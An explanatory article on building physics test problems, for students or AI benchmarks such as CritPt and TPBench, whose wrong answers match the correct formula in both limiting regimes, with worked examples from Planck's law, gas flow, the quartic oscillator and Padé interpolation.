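# Designing physics test problems whose wrong answers share the correct limits

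## Why two correct limits do not fix a formula

Many quantities in physics follow a simple formula when some parameter is very small, a different simple formula when it is very large, and a more complicated one in between. The simple formulas are usually much easier to derive, so physicists use them to check the complicated one. A proposed formula is wrong if it does not reduce to the right simple formula at each end. But a formula can match both simple formulas and still be wrong in between, sometimes badly. To test for such errors, a problem can ask for the full formula, or for a value at an intermediate parameter, and be graded on the intermediate range. Such problems can test students or AI models, and they also show how reliable it is to check only the limits.

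### One spectrum, two formulas

The radiation inside a hot, closed oven is a familiar case. Planck's law gives its energy per unit volume and unit frequency as a prefactor, which contains the temperature and some constants of nature, multiplied by

$$f(x)=\frac{x^3}{e^x-1},\qquad x=\frac{h\nu}{kT}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the frequency, $T$ is the temperature, and $h$ and $k$ are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. The number $x$ is the energy of one quantum of light divided by the typical thermal energy. It is the problem's *control parameter*, the dimensionless number whose size determines which simple description applies. The light behaves like a classical wave when $x$ is far below 1, but when $x$ is far above 1, each quantum has so much energy that the oven contains very few of them.

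A *limit* of a formula is its behaviour as the control parameter becomes very small or very large. At the small end, $e^x-1 = x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + \dots$, so

$$f(x)=x^2\left(1-\frac{x}{2}+\frac{x^2}{12}-\dots\right).$$

The dominant term, $x^2$, is the *leading behaviour*, which includes its numerical factor (here 1). The next term, $-x^3/2$, is the *first correction*. At the large end the leading behaviour is $x^3e^{-x}$ and the first correction is $x^3e^{-2x}$. The two leading forms are the Rayleigh–Jeans law and Wien's law. At $x=1$ the first is 72% too high and the second is 37% too low. The range around $x=1$, where neither form is accurate, is the *crossover*.

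Now take the formula

$$g(x)=x^2(1+x)e^{-x}.$$

This formula looks reasonable because its leading behaviour is correct in both limits, $x^2$ for small $x$ and $x^3e^{-x}$ for large $x$. The factor $1+x$ turns the square into a cube as $x$ grows, and the exponential cuts the spectrum off at high frequency. Planck's formula is the *reference answer* here, the correct formula (or set of computed values) against which a grader judges responses. The *separation* is the relative difference between a wrong answer and the reference answer at a given point.

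| $x$ | Reference answer $f$ | Wrong formula $g$ | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000995 | 0.0001000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.00951 | 0.00995 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 26.4% |
| 1.8 | 1.155 | 1.500 | 29.8% |
| 5 | 0.848 | 1.011 | 19.2% |
| 10 | 0.0454 | 0.0499 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 3.72 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.76 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.0% |

The ratio of the two formulas is $(1+x)(1-e^{-x})/x$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $e^x = 1+x+x^2$, so the relative error is largest at $x\approx1.79$. A casual reader would not notice the error on a plot, because $g$ peaks at $x\approx2.73$ and the true spectrum at $x\approx2.82$. But the total energy is 23% too large, because the area under $g$ is exactly 8 and the area under $f$ is $\pi^4/15\approx6.49$.

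A *shared-limit wrong answer* is an incorrect formula that agrees with the reference answer in every limit, to a stated order. The order matters because $g$ shares only the leading behaviour. Anyone who expands it one step further at small $x$ can reject it because it has no $-x^3/2$ term. One might therefore hope that comparing enough terms would expose every wrong formula.

### A term that neither expansion contains

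That hope fails. As $x$ shrinks to zero from above, $e^{-1/x}$ falls faster than any power of $x$, so every coefficient of its expansion in powers of $x$ is zero. In the same way, every coefficient of $e^{-x}$ in powers of $1/x$ is zero at the large end. Multiply the two, and take any function $F(x)$ that has a power-series expansion at each end. The function

$$F(x)+c\,e^{-x-1/x}$$

has the same two expansions as $F$, to all orders, for any constant $c$. At $x=1$ it differs from $F$ by $e^{-2}c\approx0.135c$. That is the largest shift anywhere, because $x+1/x$ has its minimum there; at $x=0.1$ and at $x=10$ the shift is only about $0.00004c$. Since $c$ is free, the value in the middle is free too. Honda (2014), in *On Perturbation theory improved by Strong coupling expansion*, gives this same term as an ambiguity that no comparison with the two expansions can remove.

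The argument needs a small change for the radiation spectrum, because the spectrum's expansion at large $x$ is a series of exponentials $x^3e^{-nx}$, not powers of $1/x$. The term $e^{-x-1/x}$ would be much larger than the first correction there, but $e^{-x^2-1/x}$ is eventually smaller than every $e^{-nx}$. Adding $e^{-x^2-1/x}$ to Planck's formula changes no term in the expansion at either end, but it raises the value at $x=1$ from 0.582 to 0.717, an error of 23%.

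In practice, people compare only finitely many terms of a series, and adding a simple fraction to a formula can leave all of those terms unchanged. The polaron is an electron moving through a crystal together with the distortion it causes in the lattice, and $\alpha$ measures the strength of the coupling between the two. Das Sarma (2026), in *Fourth-order perturbation theory for the Fröhlich polaron*, extended the small-$\alpha$ series for the electron's effective mass to the $\alpha^4$ term. At large $\alpha$, mathematicians have proved that the mass approaches about $0.0227\,\alpha^4$ times its bare value. Das Sarma points out that one can add $\gamma\alpha^5/(1+\alpha)^2$ to the mass without changing the known series terms or the large-$\alpha$ limit, since the extra term begins at $\alpha^5$ and grows only as $\alpha^3$. With $\gamma=0.01$, it changes the mass by 0.2% at $\alpha=1$. At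 $\alpha=6$, where Monte Carlo computation gives a mass of 5.42, it adds 1.59, or 29%.

Two limits alone never determine a function between them, but they can when combined with some further assumptions. If a function equals a convergent power series around $x=0$ and is analytic (smooth in a strict sense) for all positive $x$, then the complete series at zero determines it for all positive $x$. Planck's formula and the polaron mass meet this condition, while $e^{-x-1/x}$ fails it at zero. However, a few terms of the series are not enough. Das Sarma's four coefficients place the polaron's crossover near $\alpha=8.5$ to about 1%, but they do not determine its width. By Das Sarma's estimate, information about the width first appears at orders of several tens, far beyond direct calculation. A more useful assumption is that the answer is a ratio of polynomials of known degree, because then a finite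 number of coefficients is enough. This holds, for example, for the specific heat multiplied by the square of the temperature in a small magnetic lattice that Honda studied, when it is written in a suitable variable.

### How far apart such formulas land

Interpolation is still a useful method. Max Planck first reached the correct spectrum in 1900 by interpolating between the two laws. When a guess fits both limits, the size of its error between them depends greatly on the quantity.

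A mild case is the integral $\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int e^{-x^2-gx^4}dx$ over all $x$, with $g$ as control parameter. In *Self-Similar Crossover in Statistical Physics*, Yukalov and Gluzman built two short formulas for it, both with the correct leading behaviour at small and large $g$. One is up to 8% too low and the other up to 10.5% too high. Honda treated the same integral in a different notation and matched more terms. Two of Honda's formulas reproduce the same number of terms on each side, yet the largest error of one is 1.9% and of the other 0.085%. Matching more terms usually helped, but one formula that matched fewer terms was more accurate than another that matched more. Honda also tested 18 candidate formulas for the specific heat times the squared temperature on a magnetic lattice five sites on a side, and the best was still about 8% off near the peak.

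Interpolation is much less reliable for the polaron. Yukalov and Gluzman write that interpolations of the same problem, with correct limits on both sides, have differed by a factor of 40 in the intermediate region. These were two-point Padé approximants, ratios of polynomials whose coefficients reproduce the known terms at both ends. The report is second-hand, and cites a 1989 article by O. V. Selyugin and M. A. Smondyrev on Padé approximants for the polaron for the analysis itself. Yukalov and Gluzman also equate the factor of 40 with 1000% uncertainty, but a factor of 40 is an excess of 3900%, and an excess of 1000% is a factor of 11. *Self-Similar Interpolation in Quantum Mechanics*, a companion article by Yukalov, Yukalova and Gluzman, gives only the 1000% figure. Together, the two statements support only "a factor of ten or more".

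That is still large but believable for this system. In the Monte Carlo values that Das Sarma tabulates, the polaron's mass rises from 3.5 at $\alpha=5$ to 20.6 at $\alpha=8$, so a formula that places the rise at a slightly too low or too high $\alpha$ is wrong by a lot. Richard Feynman's variational theory, a classic treatment of the problem, gives a mass 48% too high at $\alpha=7$.

Sometimes the limits do not even determine the shape of the curve. In *Unified Approach to Crossover Phenomena*, Gluzman and Yukalov ask what can be learned about the whole range from two limiting forms, and answer "Usually, not much". They mention collective excitations whose energy, plotted against wave number, passes through a maximum and a minimum between two simple regimes.

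People who need an accurate crossover formula therefore use information from the crossover. *Canonical-ensemble scaling of Tan's contact in the trapped Tonks–Girardeau gas* (2026) contains approximants for a one-dimensional gas of strongly repelling atoms. They satisfy all the established limits by construction and use a fit only for the crossover. The largest error of the first approximant is 0.24%, which occurs in the crossover, near a control parameter of 1. Without such a fit, people have to choose among possible formulas. In *Generalized Schrieffer-Wolff transformation* (2026), a calculation for 20 spins had 21 coefficients from each end, which still left nine candidate interpolations.

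### Units, limits and symmetry

A *cheap check* (some authors say "cheap oracle") is a quick test of a formula that needs no full derivation. Three are standard.

A units check tests whether both sides of an equation have the same physical dimensions. For the radiation spectrum, it fixes only the prefactor. Since $x$ is a pure number, any function of $x$ passes, including $g$.

A limit check tests whether a formula reduces to a known simpler one at an extreme value of the control parameter. Physicists do this so routinely that they have stock phrases for it. In *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving*, Eichenlaub and Redish (2018) collected several from textbooks, all describing how the Yukawa potential $qe^{-mr}/r$ "becomes" or "reduces to" the Coulomb potential $q/r$ when $m$ goes to zero. A different potential, $q/[r(1+mr)]$, has the same limit.

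Symmetry checks test whether a formula stays the same under a change that makes no difference to the physics. For instance, the polaron's energy does not depend on the sign of the coupling constant, so a formula with odd powers of that constant must be wrong. Thermal radiation in an oven looks the same in every direction, and both $f$ and $g$ pass this check because neither contains a direction.

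These checks are appealing because they take a minute, catch many algebra slips, and work when nobody has the right answer to compare with. Eichenlaub and Redish count dimensional analysis and the examination of extreme cases among the well-known parts of good problem solving. In their interviews, students in an introductory course who had learned one of these strategies sometimes used it later without prompting. Their article also describes a failure involving a textbook's four-step recipe, which ended with a check that the result had correct units and was reasonable. The textbook's solution manual followed the recipe to find the volume occupied by sweat that evaporates during exercise, but it treated the vapour as an ideal gas in a volume of its own, even though vapour spreads through the air.

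Limit checks are even more attractive to anyone who writes an automated grader, because software can compare units and take limits in a fraction of a second, and the grader's author needs only the two easy formulas, not the hard one. But the grader then accepts $g$. It could use stronger checks, such as comparing first corrections, but the argument from $e^{-x-1/x}$ applies to any check that uses only a formula's behavior near the two limits.

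A test problem built on this gap adds an *intermediate-value check*, in which the grader compares the response with the reference answer at chosen points inside the crossover. The *tolerance* is the largest relative difference the grader accepts. With a tolerance of 5% at $x=1$, Planck's formula passes and $g$ fails by a wide margin. The problem tests whether a solver can get the crossover right, not just the limits. Since a wrong answer may also come from not knowing the physics, the problem needs a *matched control*, the same problem posed where a limiting formula is accurate. A solver who succeeds on the control and fails in the crossover has the weakness the problem is meant to detect. The share of wrong answers that pass a given set of quick checks is the *false-pass rate*, which measures the reliability of the checks rather than the solver's ability.

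## Choosing a physical quantity and computing its reference values

The radiation spectrum is a good illustration but a poor test problem, because anyone who has taken a course in quantum physics can write down Planck's law from memory, and so can any current AI model. A test needs a quantity whose crossover values take work to find. The designer works in four steps: find a quantity with two known limits, reduce it to one control parameter, confirm that the crossover is smooth and wide, and compute the reference values by two independent routes. The last step is usually by far the slowest, so rejecting weak candidates before reaching it saves time.

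### Five candidates

The frequency $\omega$ of a wave on water of depth $h$ depends on gravity $g$ and on the wavenumber $k$, which is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. The heat capacity $C$ of a crystal of $N$ atoms rises with the temperature $T$. In Peter Debye's model, the atoms vibrate as sound waves up to a maximum frequency, which sets a characteristic temperature $\Theta$. In the Landau–Zener problem, an external field moves the energy difference between two quantum states through zero at the rate $v$, and a coupling $a$ lets the system switch from one state to the other.

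For gas in a long thin tube, the Poiseuille coefficient $G$ measures how much mass flows for a given pressure gradient. It depends on the rarefaction parameter $\delta$, which is about 0.89 times the ratio of the tube's radius to the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. The last candidate is the lowest energy $E_0$ of the quartic oscillator, a quantum particle in the potential $x^2/2+\lambda x^4$. The units are chosen so that $\hbar$, the particle's mass and its frequency without the quartic term all equal 1.

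The gas values below come from *Data on Internal Rarefied Gas Flows* (Sharipov and Seleznev, 1998), a review that compares published calculations and tabulates the most reliable ones. *Study of the Quartic Anharmonic Oscillator Using the System's Wave Function Expansion* (Babenko and Nesterov, 2025) computes the oscillator energies. The crossover column gives the range from the point where the small-end leading behaviour is off by 5% to the point where the large-end leading behaviour comes within 5%.

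| Quantity | Control parameter | Small end | Large end | Crossover | Value near the middle | Source of reference values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water waves, $\omega^2/gk$ | $q=kh$ | $q$ | 1 | 0.39 to 1.9 | 0.762 at $q=1$ | Closed form, $\tanh q$ |
| Crystal heat capacity, $C/3Nk_B$ | $t=T/\Theta$ | $77.9\,t^3$ | 1 | 0.11 to 1.0 | 0.503 at $t=0.25$ | Numerical integration |
| Landau–Zener transition probability | $z=2\pi a^2/\hbar v$ | $z$ | 1 | 0.10 to 3.0 | 0.632 at $z=1$ | Closed form, $1-e^{-z}$ |
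| Gas flow in a tube, $G$ | $\delta$ | 1.505 | $\delta/4$ | 0.05 to 80 | 2.60 at $\delta=6$ | Numerical solution of a kinetic equation |
| Quartic oscillator, $E_0$ | $\lambda$ | 1/2 | $0.668\,\lambda^{1/3}$ | 0.04 to 8 | 0.696 at $\lambda=0.5$ | Convergent expansion |

Setting the two leading forms equal quickly locates the middle. For the crystal, they are equal at $t\approx0.23$, not at 1, because of the large factor 77.9.

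The Landau–Zener row shows that the choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of system. The probability of *not* switching is $e^{-z}$ at every sweep speed. This is also the standard formula for very slow sweeps, so a solver who knew only that limit would have the whole answer. The probability of switching has different leading forms for fast and slow sweeps, and both are 58% too high at $z=1$.

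### Counting the control parameters

Water waves involve four quantities ($\omega$, $g$, $k$ and $h$) and two units, the metre and the second, so there are two independent dimensionless numbers, $\omega^2/gk$ and $kh$, and the first must be a function of the second. Surface tension would add a third number. It raises $\omega^2$ by a negligible 0.03% for waves 1 m long on clean water, but by 12% for waves 5 cm long. A question about ripples in a tray therefore has two control parameters, even if the depth is the only one given.

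Counting units does not reveal an input that is already a pure number. In the gas problem, some molecules leave the wall in a random direction and the rest bounce off as light does from a mirror. The table above assumes that all of them scatter randomly. In one of Sharipov and Seleznev's tabulated calculations, $G$ at $\delta=1$ is 1.48 in that case, 1.95 if 80% scatter randomly and 2.73 if 60% do. A solver cannot work out the share that scatters randomly from $\delta$. Lee and Kim (2022), in *Statistical assessment of tangential momentum accommodation coefficient using internal flow rate model*, inferred a coefficient of this kind from flow measurements and report that it depends strongly on the roughness of the wall and the molecular structure of the gas.

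The pressure drop can make the flow depend on another parameter, the value of $\delta$ at the outlet. Sharipov and Graur (2025), in *New concept to measure the Poiseuille coefficient of rarefied gas flow*, point out that in many vacuum systems the gas is dense at the inlet and almost free of collisions at the outlet. The total flow then depends on an average of $G$ between the inlet and outlet values of $\delta$. Some experimenters have instead used the $\delta$ of the average pressure. For a round tube with $\delta=10$ at the inlet and a vacuum at the outlet, this gives an error of only about 1%, but Sharipov and Graur warn of significant errors in wide rectangular channels. It is safer to ask for $G$ itself at a stated local $\delta$.

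The question also has to define $\delta$. One group whose results appear in the 1998 review used a definition that makes $\delta$ 27% larger for the same gas, so Sharipov and Seleznev had to convert the numbers before comparing them.

### Checking that the crossover is smooth and wide

The five crossovers differ greatly in width. The one for water waves spans a factor of 5, and the one for gas flow spans a factor of about 1,600. The gas range is this wide partly because it is based on the leading behaviour alone. Near the dense end, $G$ is approximately $\delta/4+1.02$, where the constant describes gas slipping along the wall. A solver who knows this first correction is within 5% down to $\delta\approx4$, so the range from 4 to 80 does not test them. Specialists also set the boundaries by convention. *Wetted-Area Minimum and Inlet-Outlet Reciprocity in Optimal Manifolds of Rarefied Gas Flows*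 (2025) puts the transition regime at Knudsen numbers (the distance between collisions divided by the size of the channel) from 0.1 to 10.

A crossover can be too narrow to use. The function $(1+x^n)^{1/n}$ is close to 1 for small $x$ and close to $x$ for large $x$, whatever $n$ is. At $x=1$, where these two leading forms meet, the function is 1.41 for $n=2$ but only 1.035 for $n=20$. With $n=20$, a solver who used 1 below $x=1$ and $x$ above it would never be more than 3.5% wrong, so a grader with a 5% tolerance would accept the answer everywhere. The designer can test for this by comparing the reference answer with the leading forms at the point where they meet. The quantity is unsuitable unless the gap there is several times the tolerance.

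A wide crossover may still contain points where a limiting formula happens to be accurate. As $\delta$ increases from zero, $G$ falls from 1.505 to a minimum of about 1.38 near $\delta=0.3$, then rises. At $\delta=1$ the constant 1.505 is only 3% too high, and $G$ returns to that value near $\delta=1.3$. A designer who checked at $\delta=1$ because crossovers usually lie around 1 would therefore accept answers from people who had ignored collisions. By contrast, at $\delta=6$ both leading forms are 42% too low.

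The quantity should vary smoothly, because a jump or kink turns the problem into one about locating it. Phase transitions are the usual cause of such breaks. Zhu, Kökcü and Yang (2026), in *Strong-coupling expansion and two-point Padé approximation for lattice $\phi^4$ field theory*, expect none in their model on a finite lattice, but note that they may appear as the lattice size goes to infinity. A designer can avoid them by specifying a finite size. The single-site version of the same model is a good candidate, since it has known series at weak and strong coupling and an exact formula in terms of Bessel functions.

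### Two routes to the same number

For water waves or Landau–Zener, the second method can be solving the original equations numerically, which would reveal a misremembered factor in the closed form. The oscillator has no closed form, but it also needs more than one method.

The obvious approach is to extend the small-$\lambda$ series, whose coefficients *Self-similar extrapolation from weak to strong coupling* (2010) lists up to $\lambda^7$:

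$$E_0=\tfrac12+\tfrac34\lambda-\tfrac{21}{8}\lambda^2+\tfrac{333}{16}\lambda^3-\dots$$

At $\lambda=0.1$ the correct energy is 0.5591. Stopping at the $\lambda^2$ term gives 0.549 and stopping at $\lambda^3$ gives 0.570, each about 2% off. After that the sums get worse, and including all seven powers gives 0.650, 16% too high. Carl Bender and Tai Tsun Wu proved that the series diverges for every $\lambda$ other than zero.

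Babenko and Nesterov instead write the particle's wave function as a sum of the known wave functions of the ordinary oscillator, keep the first few, and find the lowest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. The result converges more slowly as $\lambda$ grows. With six functions, the energy is 0.1% too high at $\lambda=1$ and 35% too high at $\lambda=50$. With 62 functions, it is correct to 20 decimal places at $\lambda=1$, where it begins 0.80377065. The designer can check convergence by seeing which digits stop changing as functions are added.

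Digits that stop changing show only that the calculation has converged, because a wrong matrix element would also give a stable number. The second calculation should therefore share as little as possible with the first. For the oscillator, the options include integrating the Schrödinger equation step by step and using the large-$\lambda$ series, which converges when $\lambda$ is large enough. *Convergence Behavior of Variational Perturbation Expansions* describes a way to turn the divergent small-$\lambda$ series into a converging sequence of approximations to the large-$\lambda$ series.

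Computing reference values by a second route can reveal errors in published gas tables. For a tube with 80% random scattering, Sharipov and Seleznev compare five sets of published values. One set is within about 1% of the others at $\delta=0.01$, near one limit, but about 15% too low at $\delta=1$, in the crossover. They judged it erroneous, partly because its own author later obtained different numbers with colleagues. A designer who had only that table could not have known it was wrong. For flow between parallel plates, one group's value at $\delta=0.01$ was 2.21 where others found 3.05, because the group's numerical grid was too coarse.

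How closely the two routes must agree depends on the tolerance. If the reference value may be off by $\varepsilon$ and the tolerance is $\tau$, the grader is sure to reject a wrong answer only if it differs from the correct value by more than about $\tau+\varepsilon$, and sure to accept a perfect answer only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\tau$. For example, Zhu, Kökcü and Yang simulated a 16-site chain with 100 million samples, to an accuracy of about 0.0001, and expected their best formula to be off by slightly less than 0.001. The simulation would be accurate enough to grade answers to 1%, but they concede that its error makes the measured error of the formula less certain.

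The limit on precision is harder to handle for gas flow because much of the literature solves simplified versions of the Boltzmann equation, the standard equation for colliding molecules. Their results differ from those of the full equation by up to 2%, so a grader using a 1% tolerance could fail someone who had solved a simplified equation correctly. The designer must either name the equation or accept a wider tolerance. Even for the full equation, the 1998 review lists two values at $\delta=1$ under the same authors' names, 1.4499 and 1.4567. The article they come from has a published erratum, which a designer would need to read before using either value.

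### Why a fitted formula is unsafe

The gas tables are a safer source of reference values than a single formula that covers the whole range. The simplest such formula, the sum of the two leading forms, $\delta/4+1.505$, is right at both ends but 20% too high at $\delta=1$, and it has no minimum. Lee and Kim discuss a more elaborate sum, of the equations for dense gas, slip and free molecules, which they call versatile but not accurate. They used earlier numerical data to design a replacement. Another such model, by Kunze, Groll and colleagues, contains a "transition diameter" that comes from flow measurements.

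Formulas like these can be useful to engineers, but they are unsafe as reference answers because their values in the crossover are only as good as the data they were fitted to, which may be old. COMSOL's *Flow Models for Rarefied Gases*, part of a manual for simulation software, describes empirical formulas fitted to one set of calculations and adds that more accurate data exist. If the reference answer comes from such a fit, a solver who works the problem correctly can be marked wrong, while one who remembers the formula is marked right.

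Models derived from more fundamental equations can also contain fitted parts. *Extensions to the Navier-Stokes-Fourier Equations for Rarefied Transport* (2024) uses two adjustable quantities, one to set how the flow grows at large Knudsen numbers and the other to set its minimum. Its curve agrees reasonably with solutions of the Boltzmann equation, but it was tuned to do so and is therefore not a second, independent way to compute the reference values. The model in *Coupled constitutive relations* (2018) follows the Boltzmann results only up to a Knudsen number of about 1. Beyond that it contains a term proportional to the Knudsen number, whereas the true flow between plates grows only logarithmically, according to *Entropic lattice Boltzmann method for microflows*.

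The designer can store reference values as a fit if they have computed those values directly and checked the fit against them at every grading point.

### Keeping the answer out of memory

Someone who remembers $\tanh kh$ can give the frequency of a water wave at any depth without understanding why the formula has that form. To prevent this, the designer can change the number of dimensions, the dispersion relation (the rule relating a wave's frequency to its wavenumber) or a boundary condition.

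Changing the boundary condition works well for water. Suppose that a layer of fluid half as dense as water, with thickness $h$, lies between very deep water and a rigid lid. Waves on the boundary between the two fluids obey

$$\frac{\omega^2}{gk}=\frac{1}{2+\coth kh},$$

which is $kh$ for a thin layer and 1/3 for a thick one. A solver who remembers the textbook result and adjusts it to these limits would write $\tfrac13\tanh(3kh)$. Both limits are correct, but at $kh=1/3$ the answer is 30% too high. The change has turned a famous formula into a trap for people who rely on it.

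Other changes alter the problem less than they seem to. In $d$ dimensions the radiation spectrum becomes $x^d/(e^x-1)$, which is quick to derive. If a crystal's vibrations have $\omega\propto k^s$, its heat capacity in Debye's model depends only on the ratio $d/s$, so a flat sheet with $s=2$ has exactly the same curve as a one-dimensional chain with ordinary sound ($s=1$). Adding a gap, a minimum energy for each vibration, changes the problem more, but it also adds a second control parameter unless the designer removes the maximum frequency. *Radial Anharmonic Oscillator* (2019) treats the oscillator in more dimensions. Two methods in the paper agree to at least 10 digits on the leading large-coupling coefficient, so the modified problem need not be harder to check.

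Two benchmarks for AI models have turned such precautions into rules. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 research-style challenges built with more than 50 physicists. Every problem must be "search-proof", meaning that its final answer can't be found on the web but public knowledge is enough to solve it. Most challenges modify a published result, apply a known method to a particular system, or ask for a difficult step that a paper left out. The modified water-wave problem is of the first kind. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5 web search in addition to a code interpreter raised its score only from 10.6% to 12.6%, which is some evidence that the rule worked.

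CritPt's problems must also be "guess-resistant". Results in physics are often 0, 1/2 or $\pi$, and many systems share the same exponents, so a solver can reach them by faulty reasoning. CritPt therefore calls for at least one quantity specific to the system, such as a decimal number with several digits. Crossover values meet this requirement. A solver can guess that a crystal's heat capacity grows as $t^3$, but is unlikely to guess that it is 0.503 at $t=0.25$.

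Each contributor to CritPt first gets at least an hour's introduction to language models and the design rules, then submits a problem with a solution that is often more detailed than a journal article. The contributor and coordinators revise the submission together, typically over three or more rounds and in extreme cases ten, and study models' responses to find ambiguous wording and loopholes. Researchers in closely related fields then review the problem, other physicists check the algebra, and a science writer edits the text. Each challenge takes more than 40 hours of expert work on average, or more than 2,800 hours for the whole set.

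Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, set four conditions for their 57 problems. A problem must be well posed with an unambiguous solution, its solution must not be easy to find in the literature, software must be able to verify the answer, and a solver whose reasoning is faulty must not be able to guess or remember the answer. They acknowledge that these conditions are hard to enforce strictly. Almost half of the problems are new, while others draw on the authors' course material and a few come from recent papers. The answer to one research-level problem appears in a footnote of a published article, without the derivation. The authors note known shortcomings of this kind for each problem, and they point out that familiar notation may help a model recall the literature. They also gave some of the research problems to OpenAI's Deep Research, which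 searches the web, mainly to see whether it could find the solutions online, but it solved none of them.

An original problem can still be easy. TPBench includes "Blackbody in $d$ Dimensions" at its easiest level, where OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, succeeded in 97% of its attempts.

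## Constructing wrong answers that share the correct limits

A designer needs wrong answers as well as a reference answer. The designer can use them to test whether a tolerance is tight enough to reject a plausible mistake, to calculate a false-pass rate, and as options in a multiple-choice version of the problem. Each recipe below starts from a mistake that a competent solver could make and produces a wrong answer whose leading behaviour is correct in both limits.

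### Joining the two limits with a power

Let $a$ and $b$ be the leading forms at the two ends. The formula

$$(a^n+b^n)^{1/n}$$

approaches the larger of the two when $n$ is positive and the smaller when $n$ is negative. Gas flow in a tube follows the larger form at each end, so it needs a positive $n$. Water waves follow the smaller form and need a negative one. Where the two forms are equal, the result is $2^{1/n}$ times either of them, which is a factor of 2 for $n=1$, 1.41 for $n=2$ and 1.19 for $n=4$.

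This recipe reproduces the mistake of a solver who knows both limits but joins them by habit. Some contributions add ($n=1$), independent sources of noise add in quadrature ($n=2$), and the resistances of parallel wires combine through their reciprocals ($n=-1$). Each rule is right for some system, but the two limits do not determine which one applies. For the gas, the leading forms are equal near $\delta=6$, where the correct value of $G$ is 2.60. Adding them gives 3.00, which is 16% too high, and adding them in quadrature gives 2.12, which is 18% too low.

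Since $n=1$ and $n=2$ err in opposite directions, some value between them (about 1.26) gives the correct answer at the meeting point. A designer has to stay well away from that value, which can turn up by accident. Yukalov and Gluzman treat the swelling of a polymer chain whose segments repel each other. Their simplest formula has this form with $n\approx2.8$ and stays within about 1% of an accurate fit to numerical data, so it is too accurate to use as a wrong answer. With $n=1$, the same two limits give a value 49% too high when the interaction parameter is 1.

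### The quartic integral in detail

The integral

$$J(g)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-x^2-gx^4}\,dx$$

shows how two such formulas behave across a whole crossover. Its leading behaviour is 1 at small $g$ and $A\,g^{-1/4}$ at large $g$, with $A\approx1.023$. The two formulas that Yukalov and Gluzman derive for it are the power recipe with $n=-2$ and $n=-4$:

$$J_{-2}=\left(1+\frac{\sqrt g}{A^2}\right)^{-1/2},\qquad J_{-4}=\left(1+\frac{g}{A^4}\right)^{-1/4}.$$

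Computing the integral numerically gives the following errors.

| $g$ | Reference answer $J$ | Error of $J_{-2}$ | Error of $J_{-4}$ | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9928 | −3.8% | +0.5% | −1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.9445 | −7.2% | +3.6% | −1.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.8576 | −8.0% | +7.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.7721 | −7.4% | +10.1% | +1.4% |
| 3 | 0.6525 | −6.0% | +10.2% | +2.1% |
| 100 | 0.3129 | −1.6% | +3.1% | +0.7% |

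The largest errors are about 8% for $J_{-2}$ and 10.5% for $J_{-4}$, as Yukalov and Gluzman report. Their figure of 1.37% for the average at $g=1$ is also correct. At $g=3$ they give 2.21%, slightly more than the 2.1% found here.

The first corrections explain why the average's error changes sign. At small $g$ the integral begins $1-0.75g$. $J_{-2}$ begins $1-0.48\sqrt g$, which falls much too fast, while $J_{-4}$ begins $1-0.23g$, which falls too slowly. The average has half of the $\sqrt g$ term, so it starts out too low. At large $g$ the correct first correction is $-0.35\,g^{-3/4}$. $J_{-2}$ has $-0.53\,g^{-3/4}$ and $J_{-4}$ has no such term, so the average has only $-0.27\,g^{-3/4}$ and ends up too high. The average crosses the correct curve near $g=0.41$, so a grader who compared values only there would accept it at any reasonable tolerance.

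Averaging can also set the separation. Any mixture $wJ_{-2}+(1-w)J_{-4}$ keeps both leading forms because the weights add up to 1. At $g=1$, a weight of $w=0.58$ removes the error and $w=-1$ raises it to 28%. But with $w=-1$ the mixture is 1.04 at $g=0.01$, which a careful solver would reject at once because the factor $e^{-gx^4}$ makes the integral smaller than 1. Mixing can also unintentionally reduce the error. Honda found that a nine-to-one mixture of two good formulas for this integral was more accurate than either formula alone.

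### Two-point Padé approximants

A solver who knows more than the leading terms may fit a ratio of polynomials to the expansions at both limits. Banks and Torres (2013) describe the general procedure in *Two Point Padé Approximants and Duality*. They divide out any exponential factor, choose a variable in which both expansions are ordinary power series, and match as many known terms as the ratio has unknown coefficients.

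Leung and Murakowski, in *Padé Interpolation*, work through an example that can be checked by hand. A quantum system with two states, such as a spin in a magnetic field with perpendicular components 1 and $\lambda$, has the upper energy $E=\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. This is $1+\lambda^2/2$ for small $\lambda$ and $\lambda+1/(2\lambda)$ for large $\lambda$. The numerator must be one degree higher than the denominator, because $E$ grows as $\lambda$. Matching the known terms, including the absent linear term at the small end and the absent constant at the large end, then fixes everything:

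$$E_{\text{Padé}}=\frac{\lambda^3+\tfrac32\lambda^2+\tfrac32\lambda+1}{\lambda^2+\tfrac32\lambda+1}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the formula gives 1.429 instead of 1.414, about 1% too high. Matching fewer terms gives the shorter formulas $(\lambda^2+\lambda+1)/(\lambda+1)$ and $1+\lambda$, which are 6.1% and 41% too high at the same point.

The formula $g(x)=x^2(1+x)e^{-x}$, the wrong version of the radiation spectrum, also comes from this procedure. Dividing the exponential $e^{-x}$ out of Planck's formula leaves a function that goes from $x^2$ to $x^3$, and $x^2(1+x)$ is the simplest polynomial that does the same. Requiring the correct first correction at small $x$, and no constant next to $x$ in the remaining factor at large $x$, gives

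$$x^2\,\frac{2+2x+x^2}{2+x}\,e^{-x}.$$

This formula includes the $-x^3/2$ term that $g$ lacks, so a solver can't reject it for that omission. It is still 5.4% too high at $x=1$ and up to 8.2% too high near $x=2.25$.

Wrong answers built from Padé approximants are plausible because working physicists use the same method. *From Partons to Strings* (Alday, Armanini and colleagues, 2025) combines weak-coupling and strong-coupling results in a Padé model of a scattering amplitude at intermediate coupling, then confirms that the model satisfies independent constraints there. The wrong answer omits this check and presents the interpolation as a derivation.

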